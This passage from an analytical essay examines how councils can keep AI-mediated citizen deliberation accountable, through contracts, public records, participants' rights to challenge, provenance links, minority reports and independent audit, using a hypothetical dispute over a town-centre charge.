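Oleart and Palomo Hernández think better control of the tool would leave the main problem unsolved. They criticise technosolutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems, for treating the problems of deliberation as technical faults such as high cost or small scale, which draws attention away from who has power and which groups are missing. They also warn of "citizenwashing", in which companies sponsor public participation to look democratic, while consultancies sell the events.

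They draw partly on the European panels they observed. At the panel on virtual worlds, organisers gave participants headsets for a simulated meeting place, which created obstacles for older and less technically confident people and added little to the discussion. The panel made business-friendly recommendations, including close cooperation with the private sector. At a panel on studying and training abroad, organisers used AI to generate portraits of the people the policy was meant to help. Several showed women of colour, who were mostly absent from the panel.

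These examples show that adding technology can distract from a problem of representation, but not that it made the recommendations friendlier to business, since the participants may have held those views anyway. A publicly owned mediator would remove the commercial interest but would not answer the political objection. If the town-centre charge mainly divides shopkeepers from bus users, Oleart and Palomo Hernández would want organisations representing both to argue over it in public. A more accurate statement of 200 individuals' views would not create that public argument, though both organisations could use it in their campaigns.

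### What participants' approval can settle

The council might reply that 124 participants approved the statement, so they are partly responsible for it. Their approval does carry some authority, because if people are free to refuse a text and nearly all accept it, the council has good reason to treat it as their position. An official's impression of the meeting would be a weaker reason.

But the 124 saw only one of the 16 drafts, so they could judge whether they accepted it but not whether it described the group better than the other 15. In Thompson's terms, they did not choose the range of options, so whoever set that range is responsible for it.

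The participants also didn't know that 70 people had rejected the charge. A supporter could sincerely approve "residents accept a daily charge", assuming that nearly everyone agreed. The participants were not negligent in not knowing this, because only the council and its contractors had the figures.

The council could test the approval by showing participants the winning draft next to the strongest draft that reports the objections, along with the number of people on each side. If most still chose the winning draft, they would share responsibility for choosing a misleading sentence. The sentence would still misrepresent the 70, because a majority cannot accept a charge on behalf of people who reject it. The approval of 200 participants also cannot justify a claim about every resident of the town.

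Participants can therefore give a statement authority without becoming accountable for it. They do not have to explain it to any forum, and a council that tried to make them defend it would probably find it harder to recruit people next time.

### Human facilitators make these choices too

A human facilitator who writes up a meeting also decides which objections to mention and whether "some" or "most" people agreed, usually without recording why. With an AI mediator, the council can at least save the prompt and the rejected drafts. Critics who compare AI with a perfectly neutral facilitator hold it to an unfair standard. Oleart and Palomo Hernández themselves say that facilitators' and translators' biases can affect a panel's result, and that no political process can be free of bias.

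Participants can question a facilitator in the room, and a facilitator's habits affect only the meetings that person runs, whereas a developer's standard prompt can affect every council that buys the tool. Writing about criminal sentencing, Tasioulas raises the concern that an account of how an algorithm works may not give defendants reasons they can understand. Residents could have the same trouble with a predicted ranking. A facilitator's explanation is not always reliable either, because people can invent reasons after the fact.

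Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could use the Habermas Machine to write a first draft, then edit that draft before showing it to the group. That gives participants someone to question, provided the facilitator has time to read the contributions and keeps a record of the edits. Otherwise the council would have unexplained choices in both the draft and the edits.

### What to put in the contract and the public record

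The council should assign these responsibilities before the consultation starts, when nobody yet has a mistake to defend. The contract sets out who may make each decision, and the public record shows what they decided.

| Decision | What the contract should specify | What the public record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who writes it and who can object | The final wording, rejected versions and reasons |
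| Model and prompt | The version, who may change it and how much notice they must give | The prompt, the model's name and the date of any change |
| Selection rule | Who chooses it, and by what date | The rule, the alternatives considered and reasons |
| Review | Who compares the text with the contributions and can stop publication | What the reviewer found and changed |
| Publication and use | What the council may claim, and which figures must appear with the statement | The votes, and any decision that relied on the statement |

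*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends binding contract terms on how later decisions may use a system's output. In the town-centre case, such a term could forbid the council from writing "residents accept" without reporting the vote. The contract also needs to set consequences for breaches, or it will not create accountability in Bovens's sense. For example, it could require the developer to repeat the process at its own expense if it changed the prompt without permission.

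The council could adapt its public record from a list in *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for deliberating about AI systems. The list includes terms of reference, the reasons for including each group of participants, and a note of who the facilitators are and why the organisers appointed them. It also includes a charter that sets out the rules of discussion and what happens if the process breaks down. That charter would be a good place to say what the organiser should do if the group does not agree by Friday.

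Each entry should give the name or post of the person who decided, because "the project team" doesn't identify anyone to question. Officials may write more guardedly if they expect blame. Thompson discusses a similar worry about the commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later said that blaming individuals would have destroyed the commission. Thompson finds the political concern understandable but thinks the decision had serious drawbacks. Investigators need to know what individuals did wrong before they can tell which faults lie in the organisation itself.

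Thompson would also put a specific person or body in charge of monitoring the design and changing it or recommending changes when it causes problems. Otherwise the council might correct the sentence about the charge but use the same prompt for its next consultation. The record should name whoever has this job, but it doesn't need to name the residents. They can be numbered or grouped in the published figures, since they took part to give their views, not to answer for how the council uses them.

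## Letting participants challenge the result

Residents can see from the council's public record who wrote the question about the town-centre charge and who approved the statement, but they can't use the record to get the statement changed. For that they need contestation, which is the power of participants or outsiders to challenge a result or the procedure behind it and get an answer. The right answer depends on what they are challenging.

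| What the person challenges | Example | Remedy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the organisers reported their own view | "You counted me as a supporter, but I'd pay only if the buses ran later" | Correct the record and rerun any step that used it | The person whose view it is |
| What the group statement says | "It says residents accept the charge, and 70 of us don't" | Reword the clause, add the dissent, or vote on a new version | The participants together |
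| The procedure | "The question assumed there would be a charge" | Explain the choice, and repeat the step if it was unfair | Someone who did not design the procedure |
| The use made of the result | "The council says we support a £5 charge, but we discussed £3" | Correct or withdraw the claim, and reply in writing | The council first, then an outside body or a court |

Residents are the best judges of their own views, but no one resident can decide what the group's statement says. Otherwise, whoever complained last would determine the final wording. If a resident objects to the question the group was asked, the council can't resolve that objection by rewording the statement.

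Members of a citizens' jury in Jersey objected to both its conclusion and its process. According to Bailiwick Express' *Jersey citizens jury recommend permitting assisted dying*, 21.7% of the jury opposed assisted dying in the final vote. One opponent wanted palliative care to come first, and that argument belongs in the jury's report. The organisers should answer another opponent's complaint that the jury was "not a satisfactory debate".

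### A design with measures, limits and a veto

Wajdi Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a detailed system for handling challenges from participants, but reports no results from a working version.

The software first groups contributions that are close in meaning, then drafts statements. Each draft must represent the main groups, include at least one minority criticism, and name any conflict of values that remains unresolved. The software scores drafts on predicted endorsement and on three further measures:

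- Coverage is high if every group can find a clause close in meaning to something its members wrote. The software flags any group whose closest match scores below 0.7, where 1 means identical.
- Diversity is the same calculation for minority groups only. Groups count for more if they are small or distinctive, or if participants have marked their concerns as important.
- Erasure measures how far the important criticisms are from the nearest clause, so a high score is bad.

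The total is α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure, where the four weights add up to 1. Suppose two drafts about the charge have these scores:

| | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure | Total with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Residents accept the charge" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| "Most accept it, but 70 object" | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

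The weights decide which draft wins, so Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on them before the deliberation starts. They would sign a "deliberation constitution" that sets out a permitted range for each weight and when facilitators may change it. Facilitators might give more weight to diversity in early rounds and to endorsement at the end. But if the permitted range for endorsement ran from 0.25 to 0.7, they could still make either draft in the table win by adjusting the weights.

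A participant who objects to a clause submits the clause with their original contribution and an explanation of up to 100 words. The software can offer two or three other wordings. The target is to review each challenge within four hours. Unresolved disputes go to a human facilitator.

Each participant can normally submit three challenges per round, and members of under-represented groups can submit more. If a group's share of the participants is *p*, the suggested allowance for each member is 3 + 2(1 − *p*). A group that makes up 10% of participants would get 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8 challenges per member, which organisers would have to round. A group that makes up 60% would not normally count as under-represented, so its members would keep the basic three, even though the formula would give 3.8.

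Even with the extra allowance, a small group can submit far fewer challenges than a large one. Suppose the 200 residents form groups of 20, 60 and 120, and only the smallest counts as under-represented. It could submit 96 challenges in a round, compared with 360 from the largest. Together, the three groups could submit 636, which would take 53 hours to review at five minutes each. The formula is also based on a group's size rather than on how badly the draft treats its members.

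Facilitators can veto any text if they record their reasons. Participants have less power, since it might take 20% of them to force a text to be reconsidered. That would be 40 people, so the 70 residents who reject the charge could do it, but a group of 12 could not. Before the final vote, a random sample of participants reviews the text and the organisers revise it. The vote counts only if enough people take part.

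Zaghouani illustrates the process with an imaginary consultation on transport, in which 12 of 200 participants care most about disability access. The closest match to their views in the draft scores only 0.52. One of the 12 objects that the phrase "inclusive design" leaves out their main demand, wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and picks a better wording from three alternatives without needing a facilitator. This is quick and specific, but it lets one person change a statement made on behalf of all 200. The others need to see the change before they vote, including the 11 who share the concern but might have chosen different words.

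To test the design, Zaghouani proposes comparing it with human facilitation and with an AI mediator that offers no such rights. The study would also test one version without the links to contributions and another without the challenges. It would need about 750 people and cost between $11,000 and $15,000. No one has run it yet, so nobody knows whether the design works better than a vote and a minority report.

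### What links to contributions can show

Residents need to know where a sentence came from to challenge it. A provenance record links each part of a group statement to the contributions behind it, and simpler forms already exist. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes software that analysed responses to a European Union consultation on digital fairness and attached an exact quotation to every point it extracted. *Voice to Vision* (2025) links a community's planning goals to the comments that support them, drawn from over 3,000 pieces of input.

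*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that combined several people's comments into first-person stories, with citations to the original comments. The researchers returned 124 of these stories to the community. The citations are important because the "I" in a composite story doesn't refer to a single real person.

Zaghouani would link every clause of a statement to the contributions that may have influenced it. A model scores how closely the clause matches each contribution, and the display might show a resident that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced it. But a close match does not prove influence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually used the source. A model can give a correct but unfaithful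 citation by naming the capital of Germany from its training and then citing any document that agrees.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves to the wrong source. A small open model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

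The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models with extra training that rewarded correct answers were no more faithful. Larger models may do better, but the same error could easily occur in a consultation. Residents who have read a first draft tend to repeat its phrases in their criticisms, so the software might credit them with a clause that was already in the draft. Taking account of when each contribution arrived, as Zaghouani suggests, would help.

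The design also includes a more direct test, called knockout regeneration, in which the software removes a contribution, writes the clause again and checks whether it changes. Zaghouani estimates that this adds 50% to 60% to the cost of tracing by similarity alone. The test gives better evidence of cause, but it has the same weakness as removing a whole group's contributions. If 130 people make the same point, removing one person's contribution changes nothing.

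Repeated knockouts can show how a contribution usually changes the text, but not how it affected the published version. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers can't tell whether a model used a source from inputs and outputs alone, and have to examine its internal computation. Influence also doesn't guarantee that the text represents a contribution accurately. In the transport example, the disability group's contributions scored 0.72 for influence on a clause that had missed their point. A resident would probably get more use from seeing their own words beside the clause, and being asked whether it says what they meant, than from an influence score.

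### Correcting predictions before they count

Participants can also correct a mediator before it chooses a statement. The Habermas Machine runs its simulated election on predictions that participants never see. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper showing people these predictions and letting them fix mistakes during the session. In the earlier example about first-time buyers, one wrong prediction changed the winning draft, and the participant it concerned could have corrected it in seconds.

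Checking every prediction would take participants much longer, because sixteen drafts of the usual length come to about 2,000 words. Organisers might therefore show only the two or three drafts closest to winning. It would also be better to ask participants to rank the drafts themselves before showing them the prediction, because someone who is unsure may simply accept what the screen shows. A participant could also "correct" an accurate prediction to help a favourite draft. Tessler and colleagues suggest exploring such checks but have not tested them.

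### Agreement in layers

Even if the predictions were perfect, residents would still have to check the final text. In a large consultation, building that text in layers would make it easier to check. Tessler and colleagues' plan starts with 100 tables of ten people, then groups the tables into ten clusters of ten. This resembles earlier work in which a model summarised whole books in stages, starting with short passages that a person could check.

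A resident would compare the table's statement with ten opinions, the cluster's statement with ten table statements, and the final text with ten cluster statements. They would read 30 short texts instead of 1,000. AI might also help with the checking. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries.

However, a view can disappear at any layer. Gudiño-Rosero, who uses a mediator to merge lawmakers' positions into a single party position, warns that merging can compress disagreement within a group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents want more parking for disabled drivers, and one sits at each table. If every table leaves out that person's point, it never reaches a cluster. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, their point would appear in ten statements.

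Layers can also let a minority control the outcome. If the larger side wins every time, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters can decide the final statement, which is only 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes such an extreme result very unlikely, and the Habermas Machine does not simply copy the majority's view. Organisers can still reduce both risks by having each table pass on its dissenting points, with the number of people who hold them, and by having all 1,000 residents vote on the final text.

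*Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) offers some theoretical support for combining small discussions. In its mathematical model, doing so leads to better collective choices than voting without discussion. But the paper does not test whether a machine can merge statements several times without losing views.

### Minority reports, refusals and written replies

Assemblies also have older ways to deal with disagreement, which don't need AI. In a minority report, the people who lost a vote explain their reasons. *Draft citizens' assembly standards for comment* calls for a minority report where relevant, and for members to help write the main report.

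An official summary can record a minority's reasons alongside the majority's vote, as one did after a French convention on the end of life. The 184 participants, chosen by lottery, met for 27 days. *Synthèse de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), published by CESE, the state advisory council that organised the convention, reports that 75.6% of voters favoured legal assistance to die and gives the reasons of the 23.2% who were opposed. They wanted France to apply its existing law fully first, because few people knew about it or used it. They also feared for vulnerable people, and for a health system in which many professionals were strongly reluctant. The summary reports that the debates reached no conclusion on whether minors should have access, and it presents both sides.

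The convention adopted its full report with 92% support, according to CESE. If the same people voted on the report and on its main recommendation, at least roughly two-thirds of those who opposed the recommendation still accepted the report. People can evidently approve a document as a fair account of a disagreement if it states their side.

The 70 opponents of the town-centre charge could have had a paragraph like this, which they should write themselves or at least approve. Zhu and colleagues found that AI summaries represent unusual opinions less well, so a minority report written by AI could represent the opponents' views poorly.

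Participants also need to be able to reject every draft. The Habermas Machine experiments ended with a choice between two statements, but a citizens' jury of 350 people in South Australia had more freedom because it was asked under what circumstances, "if any", the state could store nuclear waste from other countries. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that two-thirds did not want to pursue the idea "under any circumstances". The jury also reported the conditions under which the other third would support it. A mediator that uses rankings could offer a similar choice by adding "none of these" to the list of drafts and publishing a statement only if it beats that option.

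Organisers may want more than a bare majority. *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, by newDemocracy, an Australian organisation that promotes such juries, recommends 80% support for a final decision, with minority views noted in the report. The statement about the charge would have missed that threshold, since 124 of the 200 residents (62%) approved it.

A longer report can show the level of support for each recommendation. IO+'s *Citizens climate assembly a test of political will to cooperate* (2025) describes a Dutch assembly of 175 people that made 23 proposals, 13 of them with more than 75% support. But even a large majority does not show why people voted yes. *The Deliberative Deficit* raises the same doubt about the Habermas Machine's rankings.

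Once the participants have voted, the council decides what to do with the result. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says a government can reject an assembly's recommendations but has to explain why. newDemocracy wants the authority to promise publicly that it will at least respond, and preferably try out or adopt what the jury recommends. The council could treat objections to the statement the same way. It could group those that make the same point and publish a reply to each group, explaining what it changed or why it changed nothing.

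### Whether people use the right to challenge

These rights help only if people notice mistakes and act on them, which most people don't do unprompted. On the platform described in *Habermolt*, only eight of 91 users ever revised an opinion their AI agent had submitted, and the records contain no revised rankings. The platform's builders suggest prompting people while they are already on the site. They also suggest asking users whether the agent got something wrong or they changed their mind, because only the first is a fault in the system.

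People often leave a text unchanged even when they are asked directly to correct it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 people in the United Kingdom write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version of each person's opinion from their paragraph, their notes or just their level of agreement. The researchers asked people to edit this version until it reflected their view. People edited the text only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small.

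In 63% of cases, people preferred the AI version to what they had written. About half of those who preferred it said that it expressed their opinion better. But other readers, who did not know which version was which, rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI text. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a further study with 669 people, warnings about such distortions did not reliably change how often participants edited the AI text or preferred it.

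The participants had nothing at stake, and some may have accepted a small distortion for the sake of clearer writing. They were also checking descriptions of their own opinions, and misreported views are probably harder to spot in a group statement. A council therefore cannot treat silence, or even approval, as proof that a text is accurate. It could ask a stranger to read the text and say what view it expresses and how strongly, then show that answer to the person whose view the text is meant to express.

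People do respond when the procedure gives everyone time for criticism, as the Habermas Machine's critique stage did. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes a similar commercial tool, Dembrane. People record their small-group conversations on their phones, and the software analyses them while everyone is still in the room, so participants can check and challenge the analysis together. The company claims almost 3,000 projects, but that figure doesn't show how often anyone corrected the software.

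### How challenges fail

Organisers can invite challenges and then ignore them. Zaghouani warns that transparency becomes "performative" if institutions add these features without responding to what people say. The design automatically checks that every challenge receives a reply on time, but an organiser could pass this check by sending everyone the same refusal. Publishing how many challenges led to a change would be more useful, as would asking participants whether the replies dealt with their points, which Zaghouani also recommends. An outside body may still have to compel organisers to answer.

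An organised group can also submit so many challenges that nobody else gets a proper reply. Zaghouani proposes flagging sudden bursts of submissions and batches with unusually similar wording, and letting people appeal if the software sets theirs aside. But shopkeepers who copy a paragraph from their trade association may all sincerely agree with it. The council can answer the paragraph once and record how many people sent it. It should not treat that number as the view of the town, since critics already complain, according to Consultation Guru, that a few directly affected residents dominate planning consultations.

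Provenance can reveal the identities of the people it is meant to protect. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to identify people from interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. From a set of 125 scientists, the researchers tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully confirm this. Each search cost $1 to $4.

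Scientists are easier to identify than most residents because they publish their work, but in a small town a neighbour may recognise someone from a single sentence about a wheelchair and a bus route. Exact quotations are the easiest links to check, but they also reveal the most about who wrote them. The council could show a full quotation only to its author and an independent reviewer, and publish a paraphrase with the number of people who made the point. Zaghouani suggests letting participants choose how much others can see, and deleting unneeded data once the process ends.

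Finally, challenges favour people with time to make them. Tessler and colleagues note that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate ordinary consultations. A right to challenge each clause gives those groups another way to do so. The allowance formula does not correct this, because a small group may be retired landlords with free time and a large one may be parents who work shifts. Organisers could keep challenges open for a week, accept them by phone and pay people for their time.

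## Putting the mediator under independent oversight

A resident who objects to the statement about the town-centre charge has to complain to the council that published it. The council chose the mediator, paid for it and may like the result, so it is a poor judge of the complaint. Independent oversight gives someone with no stake in the outcome the right to examine the process, preferably while there is still time to change it.

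### Oversight of human-run assemblies

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually split oversight among several parties. An advisory group drawn from opposing sides of the issue checks that the evidence and the programme are balanced. A guarantor, sometimes called a guardian, watches over the assembly's independence, and outside evaluators observe the sessions and report on them. Some organisers also publish a facilitation plan so that outsiders can check whether the facilitators followed it.

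Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. Its advisory panel included people from business, trade unions and environmental groups, who reviewed the plans for balance and accuracy. The panel could advise, but the organisers designed the sessions. Academic evaluators observed the assembly and surveyed its members, but they reported after it had ended, so their findings could only help the organisers of later assemblies.

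France's climate convention of 2019–20 had three guarantors. The presidents of the two houses of parliament and of the state advisory council that organised the convention each named one. The guarantors had to protect the convention's independence, but they could not make the government adopt its proposals. When the government weakened or dropped several proposals, one guarantor, the film-maker Cyril Dion, started a public petition. In both countries the overseers relied mostly on advice and publicity.

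The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)6 on deliberative democracy* (2023) asks governments to consider independent oversight of this kind. It is firmer about recruitment, which an independent body should manage and outsiders should be able to audit. It also says facilitators should leave room for disagreement and not "attempt to reach consensus at all costs". A human facilitator would break that rule by producing a joint statement from every meeting, whatever people had said, as the Habermas Machine did in its experiments.

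### What changes when the facilitator is software

A guarantor attending a meeting can notice a facilitator cutting someone off. In caucus mediation, 200 people type in private, and drafts are chosen or rejected in seconds, so there is no meeting to observe. A developer can also change the software between two sessions without anyone in the process noticing. But software can keep a complete record, and a tester can rerun the software, so the overseer's main task becomes reading records instead of watching people.

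An auditor who relies on records can mistake a bad rule for a good one. Stanford's deliberation platform gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) quotes a facilitator who worried that rigid limits could make some people anxious or silence them. An auditor could confirm from the log that everyone was given equal time without noticing that someone had stopped talking.

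The same paper describes a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that deliberated in seven languages. The organisers used Dembrane, the conversation-analysis tool, to give participants a summary in their own language at the end of the day, after facilitators had reviewed it. This catches mistakes quickly, but the facilitators were running the process, so their review was not independent.

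Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions, because the benefits of deliberation depend on people doing it themselves. They also point out that a manipulative system could be completely transparent about how it works. An overseer who can read the records but cannot act on them would offer little protection.

### Four proposals

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* calls for independent auditors with access to the logs, under an agreement that settles audit access and data handling beforehand. After each round, software would check four things:

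- Every minority group has a clause close enough to its views.
- Every clause has at least one source, with a confidence score above 0.5.
- The total erasure score stays below an agreed limit.

The misleading sentence "Residents accept a daily charge for driving into the town centre" could pass the first two checks. A source is easy to find because 130 contributions support it. It might even count as close to the opponents' views, since similarity scores can fail to reflect which side people took. Auditors would still have to read the text. The proposal does not specify who appoints them, and it does not give them power to stop anything.

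*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on research in Montréal, proposes standing panels of residents called deliberative cells. Each would have 12 to 18 voting members. The city would choose most of them by a lottery that reflects the population and reserve a few seats for interested groups. Members would receive payment, childcare and translation. They would meet every three months, and more often after a cluster of complaints or a major change in the system. City staff could advise them but not vote.

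The cell would work from two documents. A disagreement log records where people or groups differed, their reasons and what depends on the difference. A public value register lists the standards the city uses to judge a system and marks each one as broadly accepted or still disputed. If residents disagreed about whether a charge was fair to disabled drivers, for example, the register would mark fairness as disputed, and the city would need further deliberation before relying on a fairness score.

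Mushkani is inconsistent about the cell's powers. At the first checkpoint, the cell can block a project that reduces disputed values to one score without justification. Elsewhere it can only recommend a pause, while a council committee authorises the most consequential systems and an independent office hears appeals. A city adopting the cells would have to settle their powers in writing. Mushkani designed them for AI that rates streets and generates plans for public spaces, not for mediators. No city has yet used the scheme for the full cycle of buying, using and retiring a system.

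Decidim, a free participation platform that Barcelona's city council began developing in 2016, gives users a say in its software. They debate changes on their own Decidim site, and an association with elected officers helps run the project. Through its social contract, the project asks anyone who uses the software to keep the code open and make it possible to trace what happens to each proposal. But a town that installs Decidim runs its own copy, and the association does not supervise the town's consultation.

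Local control of this kind can have both benefits and risks. People Powered, a non-profit that promotes participatory democracy, notes in *Best practices for platform managers using AI* that hosts can train Decidim's AI moderator on what their own participants write. This may help it understand local speech. The guide also warns that whoever sets a moderator's rules can abuse them to decide what people may say.

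Deliberation.io is an open-source platform from university researchers in the United States, made up of modules that organisers can combine. Enríquez and colleagues list it with Polis and Decidim among platforms that build deliberative values into their design, for instance by limiting how often people comment or asking them to engage with others' views first. A community with a programmer could inspect such a module and replace it, but other communities depend on somebody else's reading of the code.

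Consulting users during design is weaker than independent oversight. De Liddo and colleagues held five workshops with 35 people from civic organisations, who wanted clear explanations of how a process reaches its result. The participants shaped the tools through their requests but gained no authority over how the tools were used later.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the overseer | What the overseer can see | Power to stop the process |
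|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group or guarantor | Usually the organisers or the commissioning body, sometimes other public institutions | Plans, evidence and meetings | Rarely, and mostly through advice or publicity |
| Independent auditors | Left open in the proposal | Logs of contributions, drafts and reviews | None in the proposal |
| Deliberative cell | The city, mostly by lottery | Disagreement logs and monitoring reports | Can recommend a pause, and perhaps block a project at the start |
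| Decidim's user governance | Members elect the association's officers | Code and public debate about changes | None over a town's consultation |
| Deliberation.io's open modules | Nobody, since anyone can inspect the code | Code | None, though a community can change its own copy |

An auditor can establish whether the mediator followed the published rule, while a residents' panel can say whether the rule was acceptable. For a single consultation, it would usually be enough to give each the right to hold back the statement until the council has publicly answered an objection. A council would find this easier to grant than the power to shut everything down, which neither body needs.

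### What open code reveals

Polis illustrates the value of open code. In a large consultation nobody can vote on every statement, so the software selects which ones to show people first. Its formula is public, and People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* presents it as a model of explainability. Anyone who suspects that the software buries certain statements can use the formula to check.

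Councils can easily find open-source platforms. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* notes that the ten best-rated platforms in People Powered's 2025 ranking are all open source. But it adds that the label can mislead when applied to AI. A developer may publish an AI system's code while keeping its training data and weights (the trained parameters) private.

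If the council had used open software around a closed language model, residents could have read the prompt requiring a shared position, the number of drafts and the majority rule. Publishing those choices would have been well worthwhile, because they caused much of the trouble with the statement about the charge. But the code would not have shown why the model left the objections out of 13 drafts, or proved that the council's server was running the published version.

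If the supplier updates the model, the same code and contributions can produce a different statement, so an auditor who arrives a month later may be unable to reproduce the published one. The council can ask for a fixed version, but suppliers eventually withdraw old models. If the model's weights are open, the council could keep its own copy, which an auditor could run on the original contributions. Even then, having the weights would not explain why the model produced a particular phrase.

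Chwalisz and colleagues worry about relying on a few large suppliers, because prices could rise or a political dispute could cut off access. They suggest open or publicly owned models, such as Spain's ALIA, but admit that these may be expensive and less capable at first. The OECD advises governments to keep ownership of their data and buy systems that work with other suppliers' products. This also helps oversight, because a council that cannot switch suppliers has little power to make its supplier fix the problems an audit finds.

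### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with the date of any change | Whether the council tested the model that wrote the statement |
| All prompts, including the developer's standard instructions | Whether the instructions favoured agreement or a particular answer |
| Settings, such as randomness, number of drafts and selection rule | Whether a rerun is comparable, and whether anyone changed the rule after seeing the ratings |
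| Contributions, in the order the model received them | Whether the text lost or distorted a view |
| All candidate statements, with predicted and real ratings | Whether a fairer draft existed, and why it lost |
| Moderation decisions and appeals | Whose contributions the software or staff removed, and why |
| Human edits | Who changed the text, and whether participants saw the change before they voted |
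| Abandoned runs | Whether someone repeated the process until the result suited them |

In the town-centre case, the rejected drafts are the most revealing record. If the council had kept only the winning draft, an auditor would have had to guess whether the system could have reported the objections.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a log that includes contributions, candidate statements, human reviews and warnings about suspected spam. The log does not list the model version, prompts or settings. An auditor with only this log could see that a statement omitted an objection but could not rerun the mediator to find out why.

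Mushkani's contract terms would fill the gap. They give the city and independent reviewers access to past and present documentation, data, models and logs, and let them interview named staff. The city and reviewers also have these rights with any supplier whose work matters to the result. A town may well get such terms from a small developer, but it is very unlikely to get them from one of the largest AI companies.

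Auditors should read moderation records carefully. People Powered says that AI moderators handle sarcasm and irony poorly, and recommends that people make the final decision on comments the software flags. If a moderator removed 20 comments from opponents of the charge and two from supporters, the auditor should read all 22 before alleging bias, because the opponents may have been ruder.

The software should write the log automatically and send a copy outside the council as it runs, because a log that officials can edit is weak evidence. The auditor needs the full text of contributions, but the public does not, given how easily a detail about someone's life can identify them.

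### Voluntary guidance

Several organisations have published advice on AI in public participation or on running assemblies, but none of it establishes an inspector with the power to make a council comply.

The Council of Europe's recommendation goes furthest on human-run processes, asking officials to explain their decisions to participants and the public, including any decision to set the results aside. But it is addressed to governments, carries no penalty for ignoring it, and does not mention AI. A Council committee is due to review the recommendation and develop a practical tool on AI in public debate. The Council's *Generative AI and democracy* (2026) concludes that safe technology is not enough, because institutions must also be able to make choices based on their own values.

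The OECD's non-binding advice to member countries is based on 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. It recommends audits, public registers of automated systems and a clear way for citizens to seek redress. It also recommends that governments offer in-person or low-tech ways to take part, and fund these with some of the money they save by using AI.

The *AI Policy* (2026) of DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, sets binding rules for its own staff, contractors and associates. They must never upload assembly participants' personal data to AI tools, and by default they don't allow outside AI note-takers in group meetings. For anyone else running an assembly, DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends the OECD's good practice principles, which draw on nearly 300 assemblies. Chwalisz and colleagues leave it to future work to produce guidance that explains the use of AI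 to participants.

People Powered's advice to organisers is also voluntary. It asks them to disclose any significant decision that AI made or supported, and to check AI output while the process is running instead of only at the end. Its *Guide to Digital Participation Platforms* (2025), written with the United Nations Development Programme, includes questions to ask about a platform's AI functions. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, the guide also advises organisations to adopt an AI policy before they deploy anything.

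A council can give this advice some force, apart from any law that applies, by copying it into its own rules and its contract with the developer. A resident could then complain that the council had broken a specific promise, which is much easier to show than a failure to follow good practice.

### Who oversees the overseers

Overseers have values too, and these affect what they approve. A panel that prizes agreement will pass statements that a panel of campaigners would reject, and a second panel appointed to check the first would have the same problem. The people who write the standards may also have commercial interests. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* uses Dembrane as an example of good practice and discloses that one of its four authors runs Dembrane. A council choosing a tool should take that into account.

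Mushkani proposes limits on overseers instead of trying to find a neutral one. Members of a cell would serve limited terms, follow conflict-of-interest rules and work with an independent facilitator. They could record a disagreement without resolving it. People who disliked the cell's conclusions could appeal to an office outside the project. The most consequential decisions would go to elected councillors, whom residents can vote out.

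This doesn't end the regress, but it makes it harder for one group's values to decide the matter unnoticed. The regress also matters less for some questions than others. Auditors who disagree about the value of consensus should still agree on whether the council changed the selection rule after the vote. They may never agree on whether majority rule was the right choice, and no audit can settle that. I think elected councillors should decide it in public, at least while the group statement is only advice.

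I think capture by the commissioning body is the more serious danger. The council pays the auditor, helps choose the panel and controls what both see. Mushkani concedes that a city can complete every document, workshop and audit without changing anything it does. The proposed answer is to tie each document to a particular decision, a named officer, an event that triggers review and a remedy. Access to past audits would let residents judge whether this works. Overseers who have not changed a decision in five years are probably too close to the council.

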